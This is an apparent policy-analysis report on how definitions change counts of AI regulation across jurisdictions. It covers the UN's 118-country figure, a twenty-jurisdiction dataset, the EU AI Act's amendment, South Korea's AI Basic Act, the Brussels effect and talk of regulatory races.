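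Other writers place the figure next to facts about domestic policy. eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on online trade, put it in the same sentence as the finding that fewer than a third of developing countries have national AI strategies. Akintaro (2024), in *United Nations raises concern over domination of AI governance by US, UK*, followed an account of the UN report by observing that only a handful of countries have laws on AI. Neither says that the 118 countries lack rules of their own, but a hurried reader could easily think so, because "governance" covers both a country's own laws and its participation in international talks.

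A country's participation in international AI initiatives does not necessarily match its domestic legislation. Vietnam and Kazakhstan were party to none of the seven initiatives, but both passed comprehensive AI laws in late 2025. The United States was party to all seven and has no such federal law. Ghana is also among the 118, although it already had a national AI strategy when the Advisory Body published its count. Someone using the figure to decide which countries need help drafting legislation would therefore include Vietnam and might omit Nigeria, which has signed two of the declarations but has no AI statute.

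### What has changed since 2024

The UN has acted on two of the Advisory Body's main recommendations. In 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which has 40 experts from every region. United Nations in India's *AI explained* (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", meaning that it assesses the evidence and governments decide how to respond. The panel's work feeds into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states that opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026.

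Every country can now take part in at least one standing international process on AI. The original sample excluded the UN, so the figure of 118 would stay the same even if every government took part.

Countries that attend do not have equal power. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July, the panel estimated that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). Governments with little computing power can speak in Geneva but have few means of influencing the companies that train the largest models.

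UN counts of AI rules can vary widely. The panel found more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, which UN News (2026) described as fragmented and rarely tested to see whether they work. Two years earlier, the Advisory Body had written of "hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles", including those that companies had adopted. The lower figure is not evidence that the number of frameworks fell.

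The small groups have also added members. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that Morocco decided to join the Global Partnership on AI after its 2024 ministerial meeting in Belgrade. The Advisory Body's rule would still count Morocco as outside, because the sample uses the partnership's 2022 declaration. About 60 countries, including Morocco, Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan and Thailand, signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, the next after Seoul. Adding that statement to the sample would reduce the number of countries outside to about 113. It would also reduce the number party to every initiative from seven to five, because the United States and Britain refused to sign.

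## Twenty middle powers with similar topics and unequal legal force

Membership of international initiatives shows which governments discuss AI together, but not whether their domestic rules are converging. Rules can converge in topics, when governments address the same subjects, such as testing or accident reports, or in duties, when they require the same kinds of people to do the same things. There is fairly strong evidence of convergence in topics but weak evidence of convergence in duties, so whether a dataset shows convergence depends on which of the two it records.

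### Agreement on principles

The usual starting point is a survey of ethics guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who recorded the values mentioned in 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, but each of these five appeared in more than half, and Jobin and colleagues concluded that a global convergence was emerging.

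None of the 84 documents is a binding law. Governments and intergovernmental bodies issued 26, while companies and their alliances issued 23, including Google's and Microsoft's principles. Many of the documents would not count as AI regulation even under the widest of the five definitions. The United States and Britain account for 34 of the 84, and no African or South American country issued any. The search method may partly explain this geographic imbalance, because it covered only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022).

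Broad labels also make agreement easier to find. "Justice and fairness" covered equality, diversity, accessibility, the right to challenge a decision, and more. A company that promised varied training data and a regulator that wanted a right of appeal would both have counted as supporting the same principle.

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to apply them. On transparency, some documents recommended that developers disclose source code, while others recommended disclosing only that they were using AI. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Some recommendations conflict, such as collecting ever larger datasets to reduce bias and giving people more control over their data. People who cite the survey only for its five shared principles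 leave out these differences.

Later work mostly reports both agreement and difference. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* accepts that guidelines largely share their principles, but notes the criticism that principles are not enough to settle practical problems. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* reports that earlier comparisons of principles, policies, regulations and standards found both similarities and differences. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* attributes some of the confusion to comparisons that put ethical guidelines beside enforceable rules, which it argues underestimate how much legal authority varies between countries.

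Testing that argument requires a dataset that records each text's topic and legal force separately. Josephine Schwab and four co-authors published one in August 2026 with *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

### How Schwab and colleagues built the dataset

Their subject is general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. The sample is the European Union and 19 others. Four are in Europe (Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland), four in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru) and three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa). The rest are Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. Schwab and colleagues call the twenty "AI middle-powers" because none is home to a frontier developer. They set the frontier at 10²⁶ computing operations to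 train a model, and published estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that. Britain qualifies even though Google DeepMind is based in London, presumably because its parent company is American.

For each jurisdiction they looked for rules in four areas, which follow a model from development to accident:

- assessing risks that could seriously harm a whole sector or society
- evaluating models, or verifying claims about them
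- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and monitoring for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

To pass their scope test, an instrument must either define general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or contain provisions in one of the four areas that respond to risks specific to such models. Two risks always count as specific: losing control of a system, and helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unless it is a strategy or white paper, the instrument must also set out something for an identified actor to do. Company pledges, court rulings and defence rules are out of scope.

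This test covers a narrow range of subjects but many legal forms. Ordinary data protection or discrimination law would usually fail it, and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention fails because it concerns AI systems in general. Strategies, guidance and even bills can pass, and 101 instruments passed in all.

Schwab and colleagues then placed each instrument in a legal tier. Hard law covers statutes and the rules made under them, and soft law covers official guidance and codes. Strategies have their own tier, and the non-binding tier covers bills and policy papers. The tier reflects an instrument's formal status, regardless of its practical effect.

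The researchers counted individual provisions, each normally one section of an instrument, and collected 382. For each, they recorded the exact text, the area, who bears the duty and how strong the language is. This distinguishes a "must" in a guideline from a "should" in a statute.

They also recorded a missing rule as a "confirmed absence" if a researcher had completed the full search for that jurisdiction and an outside expert had pointed to nothing further. If the search was incomplete, they marked the coverage as uncertain. Most trackers leave a blank in both cases. South Africa has confirmed absences in all four areas because no instrument there passes the test. Its only candidate was a draft policy that the government withdrew in April 2026.

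The 205 confirmed absences can't be a count of national gaps, because twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations. Many of the entries probably record that one instrument doesn't cover one area.

### From shared topics to shared duties

The jurisdictions look similar in the topics they cover but very different in the legal force of their provisions. All but South Africa address at least one of the four areas, and 16 address at least three. Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil account for 44 of those 85.

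The headline figures also depend on whether EU law is counted for France and Germany, where it binds companies directly. Schwab and colleagues count it in some totals but not in others. The table gives both versions, calculated from their results.

| What a jurisdiction must have to count | EU law credited to France and Germany | Own instruments only |
|---|---|---|
| A provision in at least one area | 19 | 19 |
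| Provisions in at least three areas | 16 | 15 |
| Provisions in all four areas | 11 | 9 |
| More than one provision in every area | 7 | 5 |
| Any binding provision | 12 | 10 |
| A binding duty on AI providers to report serious incidents | 3 | 1 |

The paper's 16 and 11 come from the first column, and its five and ten from the second. The five with more than one provision in every area are the European Union, Britain, Australia, Japan and Brazil. The choice of column makes little difference at the top of the table but triples the last figure, though both columns describe the same EU regime. Some of the coverage is only proposed. Chile counts among the 16 because of one bill, which has been before its legislature since 2024.

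The gap between topic and duty is clearest in evaluation, where six of the 136 provisions are binding. Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but their detailed findings list both Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act as duties that reach developers. The Korean article asks businesses to make an effort to obtain certification for high-impact AI, which is much softer than the EU requirement and may explain the inconsistency. Elsewhere, governments mostly recommend tests, run them by agreement with developers, or publish optional methods. Most of the provisions also name a kind of test without setting a pass mark.

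Governments ask for different things even when they address the same danger. On loss of control, the United Arab Emirates' ethics guidance says that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in New South Wales, Australia, covers limits on self-replication and the ability to shut a system down. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. These four jurisdictions would appear to agree in a count of topics, but a developer could meet the provisions of any one of them and fail to meet the others.

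The two binding regimes that set a computing threshold also differ. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also pass a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be in the EU's strictest class but below South Korea's threshold.

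The jurisdictions rely on similar institutions. Of the 144 public bodies in the dataset, 113 existed before they had a role in AI. Ministries and sector regulators are the largest groups, and only nine bodies are dedicated AI regulators. Using an existing regulator is quick because it already has powers over the companies concerned. But the duties it enforces apply only to those companies, and often only to the events it was set up to monitor. If an AI failure causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, there may be no duty to report it. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on the results.

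### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea show how the same data can support both conclusions.

| Measure | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| General AI statutes | 1 | 1 |
| Instruments in the dataset | 5 | 5 |
| Areas covered, out of four | 4 | 4 |
| Provisions | 25 | 16 |
| Binding instruments in the dataset | 0 | 2 |
| Binding provisions | 0 | 8 |

One measure of similarity between two countries divides the number of areas both cover by the number at least one covers. Judged by topic alone, both countries cover the same four areas, so their similarity is 100%. If only binding provisions count, Japan covers no areas, so the similarity is 0%.

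Japan and South Korea each have one general AI statute and five relevant instruments, but the instruments differ in legal force. Japan's five are four pieces of soft law and a strategy. Its statute, the AI Promotion Act, isn't among them, so it must have failed the scope test. South Korea's five include the AI Basic Act and its implementing decree, which together put risk-management duties on companies that develop AI. A reader who saw only a list of whole instruments could reasonably conclude that the two countries' approaches had converged. Counting provisions without their legal force would also mislead, since Japan would have 25 to South Korea's 16.

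Despite South Korea's lead, its AI statute creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only such provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, so the country's coverage of the fourth area is as non-binding as Japan's.

Recording each instrument's legal tier would solve only part of the problem. Britain has 12 binding provisions, in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, while South Korea has eight. None of the British provisions puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Finding that out requires reading each provision and recording who must obey it.

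The case for divergence also has a weakness, because legal form is a poor guide to behaviour in some countries. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI makes government suppliers complete check sheets on testing, with new checks after a major model update. No law compels a supplier to do this, but one that refuses may lose the sale. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. Schwab and colleagues learned this from experts, not from the texts, and they interviewed experts on only three of the twenty jurisdictions. The practical difference between Japan and South Korea is therefore probably smaller than the gap of eight binding provisions to none, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

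### How far to trust the figures

This version of the working paper uses data frozen on 30 July 2026, which its authors are still revising. Some details conflict. Taiwan has rules on evaluation in the summary table but none in the text. A Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts counts as hard law in the findings but appears as soft law in the reference list. That resolution is one of three instruments behind Brazil's 18 binding provisions, so reclassifying it as soft law would lower both Brazil's total and the 22%. The instruments are public, but other researchers have to request the records of individual provisions, which makes such discrepancies harder to resolve.

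The researchers used an AI model, Claude, to help extract 471 of the 587 records, and checked each field against the original text. Five people divided the jurisdictions among themselves, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean texts needed machine translation, so the South Korean half of the comparison is more likely to contain translation errors than most of the data.

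The four areas come partly from the AI Act and partly from work by the OECD and the G7. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this helps make the EU look complete. They chose the sample for regional spread and the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising from it. The sample excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so "no binding duty outside the EU" applies only to these twenty jurisdictions.

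The study's narrow subject has the largest effect on its findings. A country can have binding law on AI in hiring, credit or medicine and still score nothing in the study. The study is good evidence that few middle powers bind the developers of general-purpose models, but it provides little evidence about how well their people are protected from AI in general.

### Whether EU rules spread abroad

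Rules could also converge because one powerful regulator sets them for everyone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's main institutions. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes two forms of it. Other governments may copy EU law, or companies may apply EU standards worldwide because one product is cheaper than several versions. The second form depends partly on "non-divisibility", which means that a company can't easily separate what it sells in Europe from what it sells elsewhere.

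The standard example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which inspired privacy laws in Brazil and California and which Apple and Google adopted as their global standard. Some expect the AI Act to have the same effect. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), for instance, describes the Act's requirements as spreading globally through firms that follow the strictest rules everywhere.

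The main objection, which Christoph made in April 2026 and Schwab and colleagues summarise, is that companies can split AI compliance by market. To comply with the GDPR, firms had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, so they had no reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. But an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and others the minimum. Running two tiers is cheap because the company has already paid for the model, the expensive part.

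Companies have varied their compliance by location even with European privacy rules. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared 525 popular websites across countries. Only 28% showed cookie banners everywhere, while others showed them mainly to visitors in the EU or not at all. The sites made about half as many connections to tracking companies when researchers visited from Germany and Spain as when they visited from outside the EU. Companies that can vary their websites this way should be able to vary their documentation too.

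The evidence on AI companies is thinner. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers still use the GDPR's vocabulary, but only Mistral, a French company, explicitly refers to the AI Act, and it does so in a supplementary document. This is a weak test, because the Act's main requirements concern safety and technical documentation, which a company would not normally put in a privacy policy.

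Few governments have copied the EU AI Act so far. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted that the Act would matter abroad but have a limited Brussels effect. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found two laws in Peru that echo the EU's approach, and similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill has since failed. Peru is therefore the EU's closest imitator in CEPA's analysis, but Schwab and colleagues place it near the bottom of their sample, with prohibitions and no other rules, because they count only rules on general-purpose AI.

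Their data show EU influence in proposals. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would all put binding duties on AI providers, and a Chilean expert described that country's government bill as closely modelled on the AI Act. None of the four has passed, so only a tracker that counts bills would record them. Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which passed comprehensive AI laws in 2025, are outside the sample, so the data can't establish how far the EU model has spread.

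Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite concerns that EU-style rules fit poorly with the norms, economies and enforcement capacity of developing countries. Crum expects a looser process than copying, in which regulators watch one another's results and borrow selectively, and the EU also learns from others. Governments would then address similar topics long before they imposed similar duties, which is roughly the pattern in the twenty jurisdictions. The same pattern could arise if governments were simply drawing on the same international principles.

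Lists of national law leave out the commercial form of the Brussels effect. Switzerland has only one instrument in the dataset, and experts attributed this partly to the AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. A Swiss company that sells AI in Germany must comply with the Act, whatever Swiss law requires. Switzerland's single instrument could therefore indicate a governance gap, or it could mean that EU rules already regulate some AI there.

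The strongest case for a commercial Brussels effect concerns the most advanced models. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. Christoph also treats these models as a possible exception if the EU specifies its requirements early enough. But the code binds only the companies that sign it, and the EU's 2026 amendments removed the European Commission's power to extend it to everyone. Companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's own duties, but they can choose other ways to comply.

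## Eight jurisdictions counted under five definitions

This section counts the same eight jurisdictions under each definition, so any difference between two counts must come from the definition. The eight are the EU, China, the United States at federal level, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil and India. They include the countries that build most of the leading AI models and several governments that have so far chosen not to pass a comprehensive statute. All eight are large, and none is among the poorer countries with few AI rules of any kind, so the shares below do not represent the world as a whole.

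Each cell gives the earliest clear example of the kind of instrument that a definition adds, with its date and its status in December 2026. Each definition includes those to its left, so a jurisdiction's first instrument under any definition is the earliest in that column or the columns to its left. A statute counts in the second column only if it has a provision written for AI, even if that provision is just a definition. An older law counts in the fourth only if a court or regulator has relied on it for AI. A longer search could find earlier examples for some cells.

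| Jurisdiction | 1. Comprehensive statute | 2. Any AI statute | 3. AI-specific executive rule | 4. Older or sectoral law, or procurement rule | 5. Strategy or soft law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, June 2024; applies in stages until 2028 | Digital Europe Programme, April 2021, which funds AI; in force | Decision creating the AI Office, January 2024; in force | General Data Protection Regulation, 2016; in force | *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, April 2018; overtaken by later plans |
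| China | None | AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, October 2025; in force | Recommendation algorithm rules, December 2021; in force | Cybersecurity Law, 2016; in force | AI development plan, July 2017; runs to 2030 |
| United States | None | Defence authorisation act, August 2018; in force | Order on American leadership in AI, February 2019; in force | Civil Rights Act, 1964; in force | Research strategy, October 2016; replaced |
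| South Korea | AI Basic Act, December 2024; in force, most fines deferred | Ban on election deepfakes, December 2023; in force | Decree under the AI Basic Act, January 2026; in force | Personal Information Protection Act, 2011; in force | AI research strategy, May 2018; replaced |
| Japan | None | Data-use act that defines AI, December 2016; in force | No clear example | Act on the Protection of Personal Information, 2003; in force | AI technology strategy, March 2017; replaced |
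| United Kingdom | None | Data (Use and Access) Act, June 2025; in force | Takeover rules that list AI companies, 2021; in force | Equality Act, 2010; in force | AI Sector Deal, April 2018; replaced |
| Brazil | None; bill before the Chamber of Deputies | Heavier penalty for abuse of women that uses AI, April 2025; in force | Electoral court's rules on AI, February 2024; updated for 2026 | General data protection law, 2018; in force | National strategy, April 2021; in force |
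| India | None | One, by Stanford HAI's count | Labelling rules for synthetic media, February 2026; in force | Information Technology Act, 2000; in force | National strategy, June 2018; guidelines added in November 2025 |

Regulators have used most of the laws in the fourth column against well-known AI products. South Korea's privacy commission fined the maker of the Iruda chatbot in 2021, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and Japan's privacy commission warned OpenAI that year. In 2024 Brazil's data protection authority barred Meta for about two months from training AI on Brazilians' posts. A US federal judge also let a Civil Rights Act discrimination claim over Workday's hiring software go ahead.

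### The EU's AI Act after its first amendment

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets duties for high-risk systems, requires disclosure of AI use for some other systems, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. It does not regulate other AI systems. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026; Regulation 2026/1744), the first substantive amendment to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The timetable below combines its effects with the dates in *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026.

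| Duties | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but some generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
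| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The EU's stated reason for the delay is that the system for checking compliance was not ready. A company that follows an official technical standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. Many national authorities were late too.

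The amendment also softens several duties. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. A narrower definition of "safety component" takes some systems out of the high-risk class, and companies slightly too big to count as small now get some of the concessions that small ones had. The new ban, by contrast, adds a restriction: a company may not sell an image generator that is intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

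National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act overregulates, that the changes are mostly cosmetic, and that the EU has only given itself more time. The two views are compatible, since the Omnibus delays the high-risk duties but keeps nearly all of them.

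The amendment does not change the count under any of the five definitions, because the Act was in force before it and still is. Trackers could also date the amendment differently. European Parliament Research says Parliament and the Council adopted it on 29 May, while the Regulation gives 16 June for Parliament and 29 June for the Council.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the country's framework AI statute in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the law covers only high-impact AI, safety duties for high-performance AI, and transparency for generative AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* adds that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

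South Korea's penalties are light. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists grounds for a fine, including failing to appoint a local representative, defying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. The largest fine is just over 20,000 US dollars, less than a thousandth of the EU's maximum. The ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death, according to the US International Trade Administration. South Korea therefore meets the narrowest definition, although it is not yet punishing most violations of its statute.

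The Assembly has already amended the act. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies must give AI products priority when they review what to buy, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). This procurement rule counts as regulation under the fourth definition, although its purpose is to help the industry sell. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) describes an October amendment that requires recipients of public money to share the AI training data they build with that money.

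On 6 November, South Korea's national AI strategy committee decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence, which the act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). A tracker that lists only new statutes will probably record little from South Korea in the next few years, however much the country's rules change.

### Japan, Brazil and India

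Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act requires the government to write a basic plan for AI and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. Companies are supposed to cooperate with official measures. If a company's AI violates people's rights, the government can publish the company's name, according to Simpson's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*.

Whether that amounts to "duties on private parties" is a judgement. The table does not count it, because a company can ignore the duty to cooperate without legal penalty. Counting it would bring the number of comprehensive statutes among the eight to three. The practical difference from South Korea is small for now, since most Korean fines are on hold, but it should grow when the grace period ends.

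By contrast, Brazil's bill contains real duties but has no legal force. The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, after almost 200 amendments. The bill would sort AI systems into levels by their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights, and set rules for each level (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). It would also require developers to pay rights holders for the works they use (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

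The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, and it is still there almost two years after the Senate's vote. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The talks matter because any changes the Chamber makes have to go back to the Senate. Congress then put off the vote until after the October elections.

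In November 2025 India's IT ministry published guidelines with seven principles and said that existing law could handle most risks, so India did not need a separate AI statute for the time being. In February 2026 the ministry amended its rules for online platforms, which must now label AI-made media and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. India still had no separate AI statute, but anyone who had relied on the guidelines to describe its regulation as voluntary was out of date within four months.

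### Gaps, first movers and likeness

For each definition, the table shows how many of the eight jurisdictions have no qualifying instrument, who adopted the earliest one, and how alike the eight are. Likeness is the number of pairs of jurisdictions in which both have a qualifying instrument, divided by the number in which at least one does.

| Definition | With none | Earliest instrument | Likeness |
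|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Comprehensive AI statutes | 6 of 8 (75%) | EU, June 2024 | 8% |
| 2. Any AI statute | 0 | Japan, December 2016 | 100% |
| 3. Also AI-specific executive rules | 0 | Japan, December 2016 | 100% |
| 4. Also older or sectoral law and procurement rules | 0 | United States, 1964 | 100% |
| 5. Also soft law and strategies | 0 | United States, 1964 | 100% |

The gap disappears under the second definition, so that definition is the most important to check. The result depends on India's single statute. If that law turned out to mention AI only in passing, one of the eight jurisdictions would have a gap under the second definition, and likeness would be 75%. From the third definition on, India has no gap because its labelling rules count.

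The country that counts as first changes even more easily with the definition. Japan's 2016 act on the use of public and private data defines AI technology and calls for the state to promote research on it, but does little else about AI. Stanford HAI records no AI law for any G20 country in 2016, so it must have missed this act or excluded it as irrelevant. If Japan's act is left out, the earliest text that names AI is the American defence act of August 2018. If self-driving cars count as AI, as they can in AGORA, Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act came a few weeks before the American one.

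The 1964 date is an artefact of dating laws from their passage, since Congress was not thinking about software when it passed the Civil Rights Act. No court or regulator in these examples applied an older law to AI before 2020. Dating older laws by their first use on AI puts Japan first under the fourth definition and the United States first under the fifth. The United States leads under the fifth by two months, with its research strategy of October 2016.

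Even under the narrowest definition, which jurisdiction came first depends on whether we count adoption or full application. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) puts South Korea second, which is right by date of adoption. But South Korea's law has been in force since January 2026, and the EU's Act will not apply in full until August 2028, so South Korea was first to bring a whole statute into effect.

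Very few conclusions hold under all five definitions. The EU and South Korea never have a gap, and Brazil and India are never first. The first definition is the only one under which most of the eight lack AI regulation, and they are all alike only under the others.

A likeness of 100% also means only that every jurisdiction has some rule on a subject. Several of the eight have legislated on AI-made sexual images, for example, but their rules differ. The EU's new ban applies to companies that sell an image generator and to people who use one to make them. The American Take It Down Act punishes whoever publishes such an image and makes platforms remove it. South Korea punishes making or viewing such images, according to Comparitech's *AI legislation*. A developer who sells a generator but never publishes an image therefore has duties under the EU ban that the American act doesn't impose.

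### One European act or twenty-seven

All of these results count the EU once. A ranking from early 2026 by Comparitech, a commercial website that compares technology products, counts each member state separately. It found that 33 of 178 countries are bound by comprehensive AI legislation, 27 of them through the EU's AI Act.

Comparitech's figure needs correcting. Comparitech says it focused on dedicated AI legislation and left out older law, but its six countries outside the EU appear to include China, which has only ministry measures and one article in a broader statute, and El Salvador, where one legislator complained that only one provision of the law concerns ethics. Comparitech also contradicts itself by saying that no country has addressed AI's environmental impact, then giving every EU member a point for doing so. The 27 EU members, South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan clearly meet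 the narrowest definition, for a total of 30.

| Measure, comprehensive statutes only | EU counted once | EU counted as 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| The eight jurisdictions: places in the sample | 8 | 34 |
| Places with a statute | 2 | 28 |
| Gap | 75% | 18% |
| Likeness | 8% | 69% |
| Comparitech's sample, corrected: places | 152 | 178 |
| Places with a statute | 4 | 30 |
| Gap | 97% | 83% |

Counting the EU as 27 member states instead of one jurisdiction reduces the gap among the eight from three-quarters to less than a fifth. The effect is smaller in the world sample, where most countries have no comprehensive statute either way. Measured similarity changes most, because the 27 members form 351 pairs that share one law, and those pairs make up 81% of all pairs among Comparitech's 30 clear cases. A measure of convergence based on these pairs would therefore mostly reflect the number of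 EU members.

Whether to count the Act once or 27 times depends on the question. The Act protects people in Portugal as fully as a Portuguese law would, so a count of protected people or regulated markets should credit every member state. A study of why governments legislate should count it once, because the members made one joint decision when they voted in the Council, and counting it 27 times would suggest a rush of independent legislation.

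Counting the EU as a single unit hides the laws its members pass on their own. According to Comparitech, a law Greece passed in 2022 makes private companies tell workers and job applicants when AI influences decisions about them. The EU passed the AI Act two years later. The best record would have one entry for the EU's law, with a list of the countries it binds, and separate entries for national laws. The list would need updating, because Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take on much of the EU's single-market law through a separate agreement.

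### Three kinds of regulatory race

People often cite dates and totals like these as evidence of a "race", a word that covers three kinds of competition. In a race to be first, governments hurry because early rules may become the pattern that others copy. In a race to the strictest, each government raises its standards to match or exceed the others', sometimes because its companies already meet the toughest market's rules. In a race to the loosest, each cuts rules to attract or keep companies. This last idea long predates AI regulation. In 1974 the American lawyer William Cary blamed Delaware's weak company law on competition between states for company registrations.

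Nathalie Smuha's *From a "Race to AI" to a "Race to AI Regulation"* (2021) applied the idea to AI regulation. Smuha, a legal scholar, argued that countries' open competition to lead in AI was producing a second competition over rules. Good regulation could help a country in the first race by reducing risks, giving companies legal certainty and increasing people's trust. On this account, a government can compete by adding rules as well as by cutting them. Smuha also asked how far regulators would compete, how far their rules would converge, and whether either result was desirable.

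More recent writing still uses the race metaphor but reports a change of direction. Simpson describes a race to create AI law alongside the race to dominate the technology. He calls the AI Act the "high-water mark" of comprehensive legislation and sees a later trend towards loosening limits in the name of competition and innovation. Schwab and colleagues summarise Anton Leicht's argument that the political conditions under which the EU's technology rules once spread abroad no longer exist.

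A sequence of dates isn't enough to prove a race, because governments can act at about the same time for a shared reason. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within about a year, China had issued its generative AI measures, President Biden had signed his order, and EU negotiators had agreed on a chapter on general-purpose models. All three may have been reacting to ChatGPT rather than to each other.

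Showing a race requires evidence that a government acted because of another government's rules. Useful evidence would be an official paper that gives the foreign rule as a reason, or a policy change that soon follows a rival's move and that domestic events can't explain. A race to the loosest rules also requires companies that could plausibly leave or withhold their products, and more than one government that responds.

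### Who wanted to be first

Governments like to claim firsts in AI regulation. The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls the Act "the first-ever legal framework on AI" and says that it positions Europe to lead globally. Korean officials told reporters that their safety duties for the most advanced systems were a world first, according to Jie. That claim is doubtful because the EU's duties on the riskiest general-purpose models had applied for five months when South Korea's took effect, although neither side was fully enforcing its rules then.

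Boasting afterwards about being early is weak evidence that anyone hurried. The EU took more than three years to adopt the AI Act after proposing it, then postponed its most demanding part. Brazil could have been among the first to legislate but has let its bill wait. Its leaders gave domestic reasons for the delay, an agreement with the Senate and an election. Senado Notícias reported that Presidents Trump and Xi had set AI regulation aside when they met in late September 2026, but nothing in the Chamber's timetable suggests that this affected the bill's progress.

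The evidence of a race to the strictest rules is even weaker. None of the other seven jurisdictions has matched the EU's fines, and South Korea, the only one with a comparable statute, set a maximum fine that would be negligible for a large company.

### Loosening in Europe and the United States

The strongest evidence for a race to the loosest rules comes from 2025 and 2026, when the EU and the United States both relaxed some of theirs. The eight-by-five table doesn't help judge whether such a race is happening. Since January 2025, by the table's dates, governments have filled five of its cells for the first time and emptied none, so a count of instruments would make regulation appear to be tightening.

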